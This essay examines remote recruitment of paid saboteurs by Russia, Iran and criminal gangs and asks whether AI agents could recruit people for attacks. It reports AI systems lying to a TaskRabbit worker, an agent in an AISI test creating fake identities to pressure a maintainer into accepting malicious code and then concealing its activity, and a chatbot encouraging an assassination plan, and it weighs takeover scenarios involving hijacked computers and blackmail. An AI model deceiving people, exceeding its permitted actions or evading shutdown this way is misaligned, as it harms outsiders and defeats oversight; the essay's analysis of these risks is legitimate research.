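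Ukraine and Russia accuse each other of this kind of recruitment. The accusations alone are weak evidence, since each side could be copying the other's propaganda, but independent reporters found teenagers on both sides of the front who burned signalling cabinets for money, some without knowing whom it helped. It is therefore unlikely that only Russian intelligence can recruit this way.

### Iran's recruits in Israel

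Israel has charged at least 60 of its citizens with spying for Iran since 2023, according to a CNN investigation described in IBTimes UK's *At Least 60 Israelis Have Now Been Charged With Spying for Iran*. Shin Bet, Israel's domestic security service, says prosecutors indicted 25 Israelis and foreign residents in 2025, it thwarted 120 Iranian espionage incidents that year, and attempts to recruit Israelis rose by 400 percent. Courts will examine the allegations in the indictments, but the increase in recruitment attempts is solely Shin Bet's own measure, and better reporting by the public could account for part of it.

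Israeli officials say that Iranian agents send thousands of messages offering paid work. There have been 60 indictments, which suggests that perhaps a few percent of people or fewer accept. This estimate is very rough because nobody has published the number of messages, and the indictments don't include recruits whom Shin Bet missed.

The first jobs are trivial, such as photographing a product in a supermarket or spraying graffiti. Later ones have included filming army bases and politicians' homes, burning vehicles and, in some cases, murder. *Iran's Israeli spy network* (Crissy, 2026) describes the case of Vladislav Victorsson, whom prosecutors accuse of hiding money, setting vehicles on fire and agreeing to consider an assassination. Investigators say the main task of seven young men from Jerusalem was to kill a nuclear scientist and a mayor.

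The only violence completed in these accounts was damage to property, including burned vehicles. An army reservist whose handler allegedly offered him $33,000 to kill his commander did not do it. NEWSru.co.il's *Подано обвинение против четырех подозреваемых в работе на иранскую разведку* reports that two air force technicians told interrogators that contact ended when they refused tasks involving weapons. This claim helps their defense, but investigators also accuse them of later trying to restore contact for the money, which suggests they objected to violence but not to helping Iran.

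The total of 60 is therefore much stronger evidence of how many people will take small, paid jobs from an enemy state than of how many would kill for it. Not all 60 were purely remote recruits. Moti Maman, the 72-year-old whose arrest in September 2024 first drew attention to the campaign, allegedly entered Iran twice.

An indictment from April 2026 shows that a handler can badly misjudge a recruit. The main defendant allegedly received more than 76,000 shekels and tried to hire other people for an assault and a car fire. He had also falsely claimed to have served in military intelligence. When the handler wanted secret plans for an attack on Iran, a second man used AI to forge them, according to Sada El-Balad's *التجسس لصالح إيران .. اعتقال إسرائيليين زورا وثائق استخباراتية عن تل أبيب وطهران*. The handler could not easily check from Iran whether the documents were real, but he could put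 pressure on the main defendant and reportedly threatened his family, according to i24NEWS's *Israel arrests two citizens over alleged Iran espionage recruitment plot*.

### Swedish networks and violence for hire

Iran has reportedly relied on existing groups in Europe. ICCT describes Foxtrot, a criminal network based in Sweden, as one of Iran's assets there. It also hypothesises that Russia may have subcontracted some Scandinavian operations to Iran, which would help explain why ICCT's dataset contains so few Russian attacks in the region, but the low number is weak evidence for this. A group that IBTimes UK links to Iran's recruiters has claimed at least 17 arson attacks on Jewish sites in Britain and Belgium, though this does not establish who paid for them.

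Foxtrot and similar gangs can use this method without a state behind them. Europol, the EU's police agency, runs a task force called GRIMM against what it calls "violence as a service", in which organisers hire people online, often minors, for assaults, bombings and murders. In its first year, GRIMM led to 280 arrests and identified more than 1,400 people linked to such crimes, according to AP's *Europol task force nets 280 arrests as ‘violence for hire’ spreads* (2026). More than half of those arrested had ties to Swedish networks, and a few were 10 to 12 years old, according to Blick's *La Suède arrête 280 personnes liées au crime organisé*.

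Europol has said that children are being recruited on an "industrial scale" (ABC News, *Children are being recruited as criminals at an 'industrial scale'*, 2026). The 1,400 people arrested are a firmer guide to scale, though they include organisers and helpers as well as recruits, and may not all have been convicted. In these cases, gangs got young people they had found online to attempt murder, whereas most of Russia's European recruits only had to damage property.

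The gangs also supply much of what an attack requires. According to Adnkronos' *Violenza su commissione*, Europol describes a chain in which one person orders and funds the attack, another finds someone to carry it out, and others provide weapons, transport or payment. A 21-year-old Swede whom Spanish police arrested in August 2026 is suspected of involvement in about 20 serious attacks. He allegedly trained young recruits and supplied their guns and explosives.

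That August and September, police in Spain, Morocco and France arrested him and four other alleged organisers who were working from abroad. When the Swedish police announced GRIMM's first-year results in April 2026, they said that gangs were still recruiting young people despite the 280 arrests, according to Blick. One officer concluded that investigations and prosecutions alone were not enough.

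## AI systems that hire, persuade or pressure people

As far as anyone knows, every recruiter in the cases so far was a person. AI systems have also offered strangers work, argued with them and pressured them, but mostly for harmless purposes or in tests. The main example from ordinary use is an online job marketplace, where it is often unclear whether an AI agent or a person set the task.

### Paid tasks on RentAHuman

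The best-known early example is a test that OpenAI reported in March 2023. Its model GPT-4 messaged a worker on TaskRabbit, a site for hiring people to run errands, to get help with a CAPTCHA, a puzzle that websites use to keep out bots. The worker asked whether it was a robot, and GPT-4 replied that it had a vision impairment. Researchers handled the web browsing, so the test showed that the model could invent a useful lie, but not that it could hire someone unaided.

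RentAHuman needs much less human help. The software engineer Alexander Liteplo launched it in February 2026 so that AI agents could hire people for physical tasks, according to Qazinform's *AI now hires humans for physical world tasks*. An agent can connect to the site directly, search for workers by location, skills and price, and post a job. The Decoder's *A new platform lets AI agents pay humans* reported that one early listing offered $100 for holding up a sign in a crowded place saying that an AI had paid for it, and judged that the site was probably a gimmick.

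RentAHuman claimed 81,000 registered workers soon after its launch, 539,000 within two weeks, and more than 787,000 profiles on its homepage by December 2026. These figures are poor evidence of how many people work through the site, because a profile only shows that someone filled in a form. The News International's *Rent-a-Human lets AI agents hire people for real world tasks* compared the 81,000 workers with about 80 active AI agents, and added that few users had reportedly connected the cryptocurrency wallet they needed to receive payment.

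There appears to be no public total of completed tasks, but two studies of the site's listings suggest the number is small. Mehta and Deshkumar (2026), in *Security Risks of AI Agents Hiring Humans*, collected the 303 listings visible on 20 February 2026. Of these, 37 were marked "completed", but 35 of those showed no hired worker. Posters can evidently mark a job completed without hiring anyone, so the status does not prove that any work was done.

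One listing can seek hundreds of workers for the same job, and the 303 listings offered 12,049 places in total. Workers seem to have filled about 295 of these places, mostly in bulk social media jobs, although the paper's figures on this conflict. One of the researchers tried a job that involved following an Instagram page and sending a screenshot as proof, but the poster never accepted his application or paid him. Handlers often fail to pay sabotage recruits as well.

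*Measuring Proof Burden in Public Bounty Listings* (YeckehZaare, 2026) examined 981 listings from 31 May, all but one of them on RentAHuman. More than half (531) were marked "cancelled". The study covers what posters asked for and has no data on finished work or payments, so it doesn't show how many jobs people did. Some people have probably earned money through the site, and one user said on X in its first days that they had been paid. But neither dataset supports the idea that hundreds of thousands of people are working for AI agents.

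It is even harder to tell how many tasks AI agents set. In the February data, 99 of the 303 listings arrived through channels built for software rather than the website's form. The busiest account posted 20 listings a median of 28 seconds apart, and some posters told workers to send their results to an address that only a program could use. Mehta and Deshkumar read these patterns as signs of automation, but accept that a person could have been behind any listing. Fast posting shows that software submitted the jobs, but a person may have written them and told the software when to post.

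By May the share looked smaller. Of the 779 listings that YeckehZaare counted as real tasks, 676 were labelled as posted by humans and 72 (9 percent), from only 20 display names, as posted by AI agents or bots. The labels are unreliable, because in February the site had described 300 of its 303 posters as human, including nearly everyone who used the software channels. A third is therefore probably too high for the share of tasks set by AI agents, and 9 percent could be too low or too high. Neither figure measures how often an AI agent came up with a task on its own.

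It can be hard to tell whether a person is behind an AI agent's request. In February an agent offered to pay someone to hand a man called David a cold Pepsi at the door of a Barcelona club at exactly 19:30. Mehta and Deshkumar, apparently describing the same listing, say it had no apparent human review. But the text quoted in *The AI Criminal Mastermind*, a legal paper by Joshua Krook, begins "My human David needs someone to meet him", so David presumably wanted the drink or the publicity.

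YeckehZaare found that 49 percent of the real tasks required physical action, 37 percent asked for a photo as proof and 27 percent asked for a video. Handlers in Europe also rely on photos and videos as proof. Mehta and Deshkumar found suspicious listings, including requests for fraudulent accounts and for someone to impersonate another person in job interviews. One poster wanted a worker to find a named individual in San Francisco and approach them in person.

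None of the six identified types of abuse involved violence or property damage. Seven simple screening rules would have flagged 51 abusive listings and one legitimate one, although a careful poster could get around them by rewording the request. An AI agent with a harmful purpose might also do better on an ordinary freelance site, where it could hide its request among far more legitimate work. Two competitors to RentAHuman had a single listing between them in May.

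### Pressure on software maintainers

In July 2026 an AI agent pressured a real person during a test of hacking skills. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that evaluates advanced AI systems, was comparing seven models on simulated computer networks. It had given them open internet access and switched off the developers' misuse filters. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, the models took 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet in ten of the 122 runs. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two.

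In the most serious case, an AI agent running on Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into a publicly used open-source project. It researched the project's maintainers, who decide which changes to accept, and created several fake identities to press one of them to approve the code, but the maintainer refused. When someone challenged the request in public, the agent edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless and considered starting again under a new identity. It also sent messages and files directly to other people, and left notes on a public site that later AI agents found and used. AISI found no evidence of real-world harm.

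Nobody had told the AI agent to deceive anyone, and AISI concluded that it did so to complete its task. In some runs, a mistake in the instructions made the task appear unsolvable within its intended limits. This mistake only partly explains the agents' behaviour, because they also exceeded those limits in other runs with correct instructions. AISI had also not told the agents to leave outsiders alone, because it assumed that models with safety training would not need that instruction.

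Willison, a software developer who writes about AI, quotes a passage from AISI's technical report that leaves open how far the AI agent realised its targets were real. If it believed the maintainer was part of the exercise, the incident is weaker evidence that such a system would knowingly manipulate someone. The evidence on capability is the same either way, because the maintainer received the same messages.

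Most of what is known comes from AISI, which declined interview requests, according to Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again*. AISI plans a review by METR, an independent evaluation group. AISI also warns that a few events under unusual conditions do not show how likely this behaviour is elsewhere.

The refusal is weak evidence of how other people would respond. A maintainer's job includes checking code from strangers, so the maintainer was a harder target than someone looking for easy money on Telegram. But the AI agent requested much less than a saboteur's handler does. The maintainer only had to approve a code change on a website and would not have knowingly committed a crime.

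A similar incident took place outside a test in February 2026. *The AI Criminal Mastermind* cites a programmer who said that an AI agent had published "a personalized hit piece" about him after he rejected its code. He believed it was trying to shame him into accepting the code. The paper presents the agent as acting autonomously, but the source is the programmer's own blog, and he would find it hard to tell whether an operator had ordered the piece.

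### Experiments on persuasion

AI systems can be very persuasive when people agree to talk to them. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, ran four experiments in which 6,923 people held 18,978 text conversations. The other party, chosen at random, was an AI system trying to persuade them, a human trying to do the same, or an AI system chatting about a neutral topic as a control. The researchers did not tell participants whether they were talking to a human.

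Three of the experiments measured opinions on ten British policy questions, on a scale from 0 to 100. The human persuaders could win cash prizes, and the best of the debaters had won world championships. The AI systems beat every group:

| Human persuaders | Change in opinion compared with the control, in points | AI's lead over them, in points |
|---|---|---|
| Random online workers | 4.7 | 8.2 |
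| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |

The AI systems' lead seems to come from the amount of information they gave. They wrote 294 words per reply almost instantly, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54. When the researchers limited the AI systems to human length and speed, they did no better than the coached debaters. The number of checkable claims in a conversation was a strong predictor of how far opinions moved, and false claims worked about as well as true ones.

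The fourth experiment tested whether people would act, by giving 2,888 people the chance to donate any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Beforehand, 1,528 of them had talked to Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 and 1,019 to one of 18 canvassers from a firm that had raised money for the charity for seven years. The remaining 341 were the control group. Claude raised the average donation by 21.3 pence compared with the control group, and the canvassers raised it by 6.6 pence, so Hackenburg and colleagues describe the AI as more than three times as effective as the canvassers.

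The multiple is uncertain because the canvassers' effect was small and could plausibly have been anywhere from 1.5 to 11.6 pence. Claude's lead of 14.7 pence is much more certain. Most of it came from bigger gifts, since the share of people who gave anything was only six percentage points higher with Claude than with the canvassers. Getting a willing donor to give more is a different task from a handler's, which is to persuade someone who would probably refuse.

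Donating is also a poor stand-in for committing a crime. The charity was respectable, the act was legal, and the money was a bonus that participants had only just received. They could give it immediately, without skill or risk, and nobody would blame them afterwards. An arsonist has to overcome moral objections, risk prison, travel to the target, and trust a stranger to pay him. He may also have days to change his mind. Facts about what £1 can do for a child address a donor's doubts fairly well, but it is hard to see what facts would reassure someone who thinks he will be arrested or cheated.

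The participants had also signed up for paid research, and in the donation study they stayed in conversation for a median of 10 minutes. Strangers on Telegram are not paid to keep reading. Hackenburg and colleagues acknowledge that these conditions would be hard to reproduce elsewhere, and that people who would not opt in might respond differently. They add that people may be more or less persuasive in speech or in person than in writing. This limitation matters less for remote recruitment, because handlers also work mostly in writing.

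The effects also faded. When the researchers offered the donors a new £1 bonus about four and a half months later, neither Claude nor the canvassers had a detectable effect. In the opinion studies, the AI systems' effect fell from 12.9 points to 1.9 over five to ten months. A handler needs a recruit to stay persuaded for only a few days, a period the follow-up did not measure. A planner could also keep talking to a recruit, as ISIS's planners did, but the researchers did not test months of repeated contact.

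Based on these results, an AI system could probably hold a persuasive conversation with a stranger who was willing to talk. The experiments don't provide an estimate of how many people would agree to burn a building after such a conversation.

### Criminal liability when the worker does not know

When one person tricks another into carrying out a crime, English law has long treated the planner as the perpetrator and the other person as an "innocent agent", provided they did not know the facts that made the act criminal. Krook gives the example of Saunders, who gave his wife a poisoned apple. She ate part of it and, not knowing about the poison, gave the rest to their child, who died. The court convicted Saunders of murder but did not convict his wife.

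If the planner is an AI agent, the law has nobody to convict in Saunders's place. Software is not a legal person and cannot have a guilty mind in the legal sense. Krook works through five scenarios to see who else might be liable:

- An AI agent commits a crime while pursuing a lawful goal.
- A user deliberately has an AI agent commit a crime.
- The user is anonymous.
- Several users give instructions together.
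- AI agents direct other AI agents, which hire people.

The analysis covers the liability of the user, the AI agent, its developer and the hired worker in each of five scenarios, which gives 20 outcomes. Only the user who deliberately orders a crime is clearly liable. In ten outcomes liability depends on what someone knew, intended or neglected, and in the other nine no one is liable.

The tally overstates the gap. Five of the nine outcomes without liability concern the AI agent, which no court could convict in any scenario. Another concerns the anonymous user, who escapes liability because the police cannot find him. The same problem of evidence already protects El Money in the case of the fires at property linked to Keir Starmer.

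A gap in criminal liability remains where nobody intended a crime. In Krook's example, a user tells an AI agent to make lots of money, and it sets up an illegal pyramid scheme, hiring people online to register the company and organise meetings. The user did not want this, the developer did not foresee it, and the workers may have known nothing of it, so possibly none of them would be guilty.

This gap would cover few of the recorded physical attacks arranged by human recruiters. Nii Mensah and Jakeem Rose did not know who wanted the London warehouse burned, but they knew they were burning it, and the court convicted them of arson. The innocent agent doctrine would mainly protect someone whom the planner had deceived about the act itself, such as the woman in Mykolaiv who reportedly thought she was delivering money.

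Krook suggests that an AI agent could divide a terrorist plan into legal errands, with one person renting storage space and another buying tickets to a sporting event. None of the workers would see the whole plan. But his list of errands doesn't include the attack itself. The AI agent would still need to find a willing attacker or deceive someone at the most dangerous stage, when a recruit has the most reason to check what they are carrying.

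His proposed reforms would make users and workers strictly liable, meaning guilty without proof of intent, where the risk is common knowledge. They would also create offences for bypassing an AI system's safeguards and hold developers liable for systemic harm, according to Help Net Security's *The AI criminal mastermind is already hiring on gig platforms*. He rejects making AI agents legal persons, since someone could copy a punished agent or restart it under a new account.

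Strict liability for workers is the hardest of these to defend, because a worker on RentAHuman had no reliable way to tell whether software had posted a task, let alone what the task was for. Yet Krook points out that if the user is anonymous, the worker may be the only person the police can identify, which would give the police a strong incentive to bring a case against the worker.

### AI agents as extremist recruiters

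A terrorist group might use AI agents to talk to recruits. ISIS's planners were limited by having to talk to each recruit themselves. *When AI Agents Recruit* (Yeo, 2026), an article from the S. Rajaratnam School of International Studies (RSIS) in Singapore, describes how the Malaysian ISIS member Muhammad Wanndy Mohamed Jedi built a following on Facebook and Telegram through an informal, personal style. This took a lot of effort and was hard to scale up. Yeo fears that an "agentic proselytiser" could find vulnerable people, approach them under invented identities and keep up personal conversations with many of them at once.

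This is a forecast, and Yeo says there is no evidence so far of organised efforts to radicalise people with chatbots. In the cases he cites, the chatbot strengthened beliefs the person already held. In 2024 Singapore detained two teenagers who had pledged allegiance to ISIS after long exchanges with chatbots, but he does not think the chatbots were the main source of their radicalisation.

Jaswant Singh Chail came closest to an attack when he entered the grounds of Windsor Castle with a crossbow in 2021, intending to kill Queen Elizabeth II. He had told a companion chatbot on the app Replika about his plan, and it replied that this was "very wise" and that he could do it. According to Help Net Security, the judge accepted that the chatbot had influenced a vulnerable man but noted that he had wanted to kill before those conversations. The chatbot had not sought him out or chosen his target,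 and it could not pay him.

Neither Yeo nor Krook cites a case of an AI agent recruiting someone for a physical attack on its own initiative, and the RentAHuman studies and AISI's report do not describe one. Such a case might be hard to recognise, because a recruit who only exchanges messages with a handler cannot easily tell whether a person is writing them. The recruiter whom OCCRP's reporters contacted already used automated menus for part of the conversation.

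Yeo identifies credible first contact as the step AI systems had yet to master, and he wants governments to ban AI agents from approaching people unasked. AISI's incident suggests that AI agents can already do the technical part of this step, since one opened accounts under false names and wrote to strangers, though it did not win the maintainer's trust. A ban would give platforms a reason to look for such accounts, but it would do less about recruits who initiate contact themselves, as Dylan Earl did on Telegram and as workers do when they apply for jobs on RentAHuman.

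## Whether an AI could do what the human handlers did

AI agents have posted jobs, written to strangers under false names and out-argued professional persuaders, though mostly in tests. No AI agent is known to have combined these steps to get an attack carried out. Human handlers had most trouble getting recruits who had agreed to a task to do it properly. Any sponsor that depends on people it cannot watch, including an AI, would have the same trouble.

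### Why control costs secrecy

In *The terrorist's dilemma*, the political scientist Jacob Shapiro asks how terrorist groups control their members and whether governments can exploit their methods. He treats this as a principal–agent problem, in which leaders have to delegate attacks, fundraising and recruitment to people who may want something different. To keep these people in line, leaders must instruct them, check on them and sometimes punish them, and the more they do this, the easier the group is to find.

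In *Bureaucracy and Control in Terrorist Organizations*, Shapiro (2008) explains why leaders and operatives often disagree. People with a talent for violence tend to want more of it than is politically useful. Operatives in hiding often know less than their leaders about the political effect of an attack, and isolation can lead a cell to value action for its own sake. In 2005, senior figures in al-Qaeda in Iraq told a cell in Ramadi to choose its victims more carefully, or people would "start fighting us in the streets".

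His model has one leader and one operative. Only the leader knows the best target, θ. He can send the operative a message about it, but a message makes it easier for the government to identify the operative and so lowers the chance that the attack succeeds. The operative then chooses a target. Even if he knew θ, he would prefer θ − d, where d is the distance between his aims and the leader's. When d is zero, the leader still has to weigh the benefit of informing the operative against the risk of exposing him. A larger d makes messages less useful, because the operative has more reason to doubt a leader whose aims differ from his own.

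The London warehouse fire fits this model well. Dylan Earl acted before his handlers had given final confirmation, so one of them told him to get approval for the place and time of the next fire in advance. This gave the handlers more control but required more messages, and police found Earl's conversations with them on his phone.

Marone's (2014) review of Shapiro's book lists four things that determine how badly a group suffers from the trade-off: how far its members' aims diverge, how selective its violence has to be, how uncertain operatives are about which attacks will help, and how much pressure the government applies. The sponsors in the recorded cases mostly did not need to be selective. ISIS welcomed almost any attack on Western civilians, and Russia seems to gain something from almost any fire at a business that supplies Ukraine, so neither had to explain much to its recruits. A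 plan to cause a catastrophe would probably require particular acts in a particular order, so the sponsor would have to tell recruits more, check on them more, or both.

Much of Shapiro's evidence, including 108 memoirs from 40 groups, comes from people who had joined a group. Paid strangers have even less in common with their sponsor than group members do. Someone willing to burn a building for money may also lie to the handler for money, as the Israelis who forged military plans for an Iranian handler allegedly did. Intermediaries add to the problem. In a chapter on terrorist finance, Shapiro argues that differing aims within a network make its financial system inefficient. The conflicting promises of payment in Earl's team fit this argument.

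Shapiro points out that terrorist leaders find it hard to punish operatives who can threaten them in return. Distance removes this difficulty, because a recruit who knows his handler only as a Telegram account can do little to him. However, the handler has few punishments available beyond withholding pay or making threats.

New ways of organising can sometimes weaken the trade-off. Between 1976 and 1979 the Provisional IRA moved to small cells, set up an internal security squad and trained members to resist interrogation. It became more secure and efficient without losing much control. Shapiro attributes this to "new organizational technology" and thinks such innovations are rare. Marone instead wonders whether the trade-off is less rigid than the book claims.

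An AI agent could answer hundreds of recruits at any hour and check every photograph they sent, so a sponsor could supervise them closely without employing more handlers. This would make supervision cheaper, but it is much less clear that it would make it safer for the sponsor, because each extra instruction would still leave a message on a recruit's phone.

### A worked example

A large supply of recruits is more useful when a plan needs only one success than when it needs several in a row. Suppose, for illustration, that each recruit has a 0.2 chance of completing his task, independently of the others. The chance that all ten recruits fail is 0.8¹⁰, or about 11 percent, so the chance of at least one success is about 89 percent. But if a plan needs five recruits to succeed in a row, its chance is 0.2⁵, or about 0.03 percent.

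Suppose also that each approach has a 10 percent chance of being reported to the authorities. The chance that ten approaches all go unreported is then 0.9¹⁰, or about 35 percent.

Recruiting more people therefore helps a sponsor who wants to harass a country and for whom any success counts, since nine recruits can fail and the sponsor can still get a fire. It hurts a sponsor with a long secret plan, because each additional person may fail or talk. Better recruits would help, but they would have to be much better, since an even chance of five successes in a row requires each to succeed about 87 percent of the time.

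The 0.03 percent figure assumes that one failure ruins the plan. If the sponsor can instead replace anyone who fails and repeat the step, each approach has an 18 percent chance of succeeding without being reported, a 72 percent chance of failing without being reported, in which case the sponsor tries again, and a 10 percent chance of being reported. The chance of finishing a step before any report is then 18 divided by 28, or 64 percent, and the chance of finishing all five steps is about 11 percent.

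An AI system that could keep hiring people to retry failed steps might have a real chance at a plan that looks hopeless if every step must work the first time. But this would only help if a failed attempt didn't make the next one harder. A failed arson attempt may lead the owner to hire guards, and a botched laboratory job may use up materials that were hard to get.

The independence assumption matters just as much. Suppose that half the time informants have got into the channel where a handler recruits. Nobody then succeeds, and each approach has a 0.2 chance of ending in a report. The other half of the time there are no informants, each recruit has a 0.4 chance of success, and nobody reports anything. The averages are still 0.2 and 0.1, but the results change:

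| Outcome | Independent results | Shared conditions |
|---|---|---|
| At least one success in ten attempts | 89% | 50% |
| Five successes in a row | 0.03% | 0.5% |
| No report from ten approaches | 35% | 55% |

When failures are correlated, recruits tend to succeed or fail together. This hurts a sponsor who needs only one success, because ten recruits no longer give him ten independent chances. It helps a sponsor who needs five successes, though 0.5 percent is still a very low chance.

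One failure can also lead to others, as when an arrest exposes other recruits whom the handler paid from the same wallet. This hurts every kind of plan, but AI recruiters might be especially vulnerable because copies of one model are likely to write in similar ways and make similar mistakes. A platform that learned to recognise one conversation might be able to block thousands, so a thousand AI conversations could be worth much less than a thousand independent attempts.

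### Human sponsors and AI systems compared

Much depends on whom the AI system works for. If ISIS or the GRU used AI agents as handlers, the agents would have the sponsor's money, reputation and people behind them. Most AI safety writers worry about an AI system that acts for itself, which compares less favourably with the human handlers.

An AI system would lack the credibility that ISIS's planners got from membership and territory. Commenters on *Request for concrete AI takeover mechanisms* suggest it could get round this by inventing whole communities to vouch for its false identities, or by sending someone money or good advice first to win their trust. Invented references would not have satisfied Munther Omar Saleh, who wanted a person of authority to vouch for strangers. Paying first is more likely to work, because it would distinguish the system from the many handlers who never pay.

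An AI system might also find sympathisers of its own. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that as people become more attached to AI systems, some may try to remove restrictions on them for ethical reasons. It says it is highly uncertain how many people would do this and how able they would be to direct a future system against human control. They would act out of conviction, so they would resemble ISIS's volunteers more than Russia's paid recruits.

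Money looks like a smaller obstacle. At €1,000 each, a hundred recruits would cost €100,000, which is a small sum for a state but would be hard to charge to a user's credit card unnoticed. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) suggests that an AI system outside human control might use cyber theft and blackmail, as rogue states do. *Memetic Judo #2*, an online essay on how an AI system without a body could affect the world, adds legal sources of income such as programming and design work. But a system that had to pay for its own servers would compete for that work with people who use similar models and already have clients.

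Territory protected ISIS's planners from arrest, though not from airstrikes, and handlers in Russia have been safer still. For an AI system, the nearest equivalent to territory is a computer whose owner does not know the system is running there or will not shut it down. *Memetic Judo #2* describes copies running across a network of hijacked computers, but says it is unclear how well a large model would run that way. If it ran badly, the system would depend on a few large data centres, whose owners could shut it down.

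The system would also start without people on the ground. Russia had specialists to build the courier parcels, and ISIS could call on suppliers in India and a commander's relatives in Australia. An AI system would have to hire a stranger as its first intermediary. This is possible, since Earl found his handlers online and then had a team at the warehouse within a day. But the system would have to rely on someone like Earl, who exaggerated his contacts and experience, for all its information about the team.

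Technical help is harder to compare. An AI system with expert knowledge could advise a recruit more patiently than an ISIS planner with a video, if its safeguards failed or someone had removed them. But it could not hand over parts or see what the recruit left out of his photographs. The Hyderabad plot suggests that getting physical supplies was at least as much of a problem as getting instructions.

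AI has a much clearer advantage in languages. ISIS had to match planners to regions by nationality and language, and translation slowed its propaganda. In RSIS's *When AI Agents Recruit*, Yeo describes how the Indonesian ideologue Aman Abdurrahman built his reputation in prison by translating jihadist texts from Arabic. Software can now translate such texts. Trend Micro's *One Man, One AI, One Fake Persona* describes a Russian speaker who ran a political Telegram channel aimed at Americans for five years, and from September 2025 used AI to automate its posts. He had bypassed the safeguards on Google's Gemini and also used it for fraud. Trend Micro sells protection against such schemes, and the man wanted money rather than recruits, but the case shows that one person no longer needs a staff to keep up a foreign identity.

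AI systems could also hold far more conversations at once than human handlers. ISIS depended on a few prolific planners such as Rachid Kassim, but killing one talented recruiter would not end an AI recruitment campaign. The main human constraint would then be the recruits, because each of them would still have to travel, act and avoid arrest.

The most important difference may be that Russia can survive exposure and an AI system might not. *The Memetic Cocoon Threat Model* considers a system that can shape beliefs on a large scale but would risk detection and shutdown if it tried to seize infrastructure. It argues that the best strategy for such a system would be to build broad human support before attempting more direct action. On that reasoning, hiring arsonists on Telegram would be a mistake, because the system would risk being shut down for as little as a burned warehouse.

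However, exposing a recruit does not necessarily expose the system. Roman Lavrynovych's arrest, for example, did not reveal who El Money was. The system would risk exposure through anything that connected the account to a particular computer or payment, and that risk would grow as the campaign went on.

### Who argues from these cases

Hardly any AI safety writing seems to use ISIS's planners or Russia's recruits as a precedent. Other comparisons are more common. *Superintelligence Strategy* moves from the tactics of rogue states to a scenario in which an AI system hacks robots and uses them to spread bioweapons. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) gives robots and the Stuxnet worm as examples of software acting on the physical world. *Memetic Judo #2* compares an AI to a dictator, who also could not invade another country on his own.

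Like the crime boss in prison, the dictator is a weak precedent because he already has people who obey him. *Memetic Judo #2* does list strangers who might help an AI system, including remote workers who do not know whom they work for, blackmail victims, and terrorists. The only helper it names is Ted Kaczynski, the American bomber, who worked alone and had no handler. *The AI Criminal Mastermind* is closer to the subject, but its model is the planner in a heist film who tells each specialist only part of the plan.

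A commenter in the MIRI thread suggests that an AI system could contact a terrorist group online, prove its abilities with a cyberattack or stolen secrets, and trade further help for weapons or hardware. The system would then have an organisation on the ground without having to build one. But the group would have good reason to suspect a trap, since informants have approached many of its supporters. Its leaders would also have aims of their own.

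Timing may partly explain why the human cases are missing. MIRI made its appeal in 2014, when ISIS was only beginning to guide attackers abroad. Many later writers had in mind AI systems far more capable than any person, and clumsy human handlers may seem too low a standard for such systems. *Memetic Judo #2* deliberately does not assume superintelligence. Its AI system has at least the skills of a human expert, and it processes data and copies itself far faster than a person could work. The human cases are an obvious starting point for judging what such a system could do.

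Terrorism researchers have made the connection more readily, but they mostly discuss AI as a tool for human groups. Gartenstein-Ross, Shear and Jones (2019), in *Virtual Plotters. Drones. Weaponized AI?*, use ISIS's planners to illustrate how armed groups adopt new technology. In their account, a group's early attempts often fail, companies improve the product for ordinary customers, the group then has a breakthrough, and governments and companies respond. They expected such groups to use AI for recruitment, financing, surveillance and attack planning.

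Their argument is a useful warning against dismissing AI recruiters just because the first ones achieve little. ISIS's early online contacts had poor security and many of their recruits went to prison, but the group learned. The same history also supports a less alarming reading, since the breakthrough drew a response and the number of remotely planned plots then fell sharply. Gartenstein-Ross and colleagues acknowledge that the pattern is not inevitable. Seven years after they wrote, Yeo found signs that ISIS and its supporters were using AI for translation and propaganda, but no organised use of chatbots to radicalise people.

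Yeo's own claim is fairly modest. He expects AI agents to extend recruiters' reach but thinks they may not fundamentally change how recruitment works.

The National Interest's *Artificial Intelligence and the Rise of the Bots* describes a scenario in which AI systems incite violence without any human sponsor. It calls this "heteromated terrorism", from a term for machines that get people to do essential work for them. The article compares ISIS's propaganda with that of a Russian troll farm, and warns that states fighting such a campaign would have no targets to bomb or country to sanction.

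Its two main examples support this only weakly. Tay, a Microsoft chatbot, began posting racist messages in 2016 after users taught it to, but there is no sign that anyone acted on them. Edgar Maddison Welch took a rifle into a Washington pizzeria that year because of a conspiracy theory that bots had helped to spread. Nobody assigned him the task or asked for proof, so his case resembles an inspired attack more than a directed one. The article also cites a finding that 20 percent of Facebook users accept friend requests from anyone. That makes contact easy, but it is little evidence of how many of those users would act on a stranger's request.

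### People ran every step

In the recorded attacks, as far as anyone knows, people chose the targets, judged the recruits' excuses, moved the money and decided when to stop trusting someone. The cases therefore cannot show that an AI system would manage the whole process, even if every handler had succeeded.

Handlers did much of this work in text, which AI systems produce well. That is a good reason to apply the precedent to AI for first contact, instructions and encouragement, but a weaker one for deciding whom to believe. An AI system might compare a recruit's statements more carefully than a tired handler would, but it would have to rely on the same photographs and messages.

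It is also unclear how much of the necessary work can be done through text. *Analysing a 2036 takeover scenario* questions the Cold Takes argument on this point, asking whether several hundred million highly capable workers would need to do only desk and online tasks. A commenter on the MIRI thread had a related doubt about an AI system that builds a secret society of devoted followers. Each action sounded to the commenter like something many people know how to do, but the whole plan seemed hardly more realistic than one based on nanotechnology. The worked example similarly shows that a plan can be very unlikely even when each of its steps is fairly likely.

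Capability alone would not be enough. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* points out that a system must also tend to use its abilities against human intentions, or someone must direct it to. Handlers for ISIS and Russia already had a purpose when they contacted anyone, so their record is not evidence about whether an AI would meet either condition.

### Recruits were unreliable

Sceptics complained that planners could not control ISIS's recruits, and the same applies to many of the paid saboteurs. They acted too early, dropped weapons, exaggerated their abilities or went to the police. One reply is that AI systems persuade better than people do. The experiments by Hackenburg and his co-authors found this, at least with participants who had agreed to talk.

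Persuasion addresses only part of the problem. It might get more people to agree and might steady someone who was losing his nerve, as the planner did in Ansbach, but it would not make recruits more careful or honest. Even if better persuasion doubled each recruit's chance of success in the worked example to 0.4, the chance of five successes in a row would be only about 1 percent.

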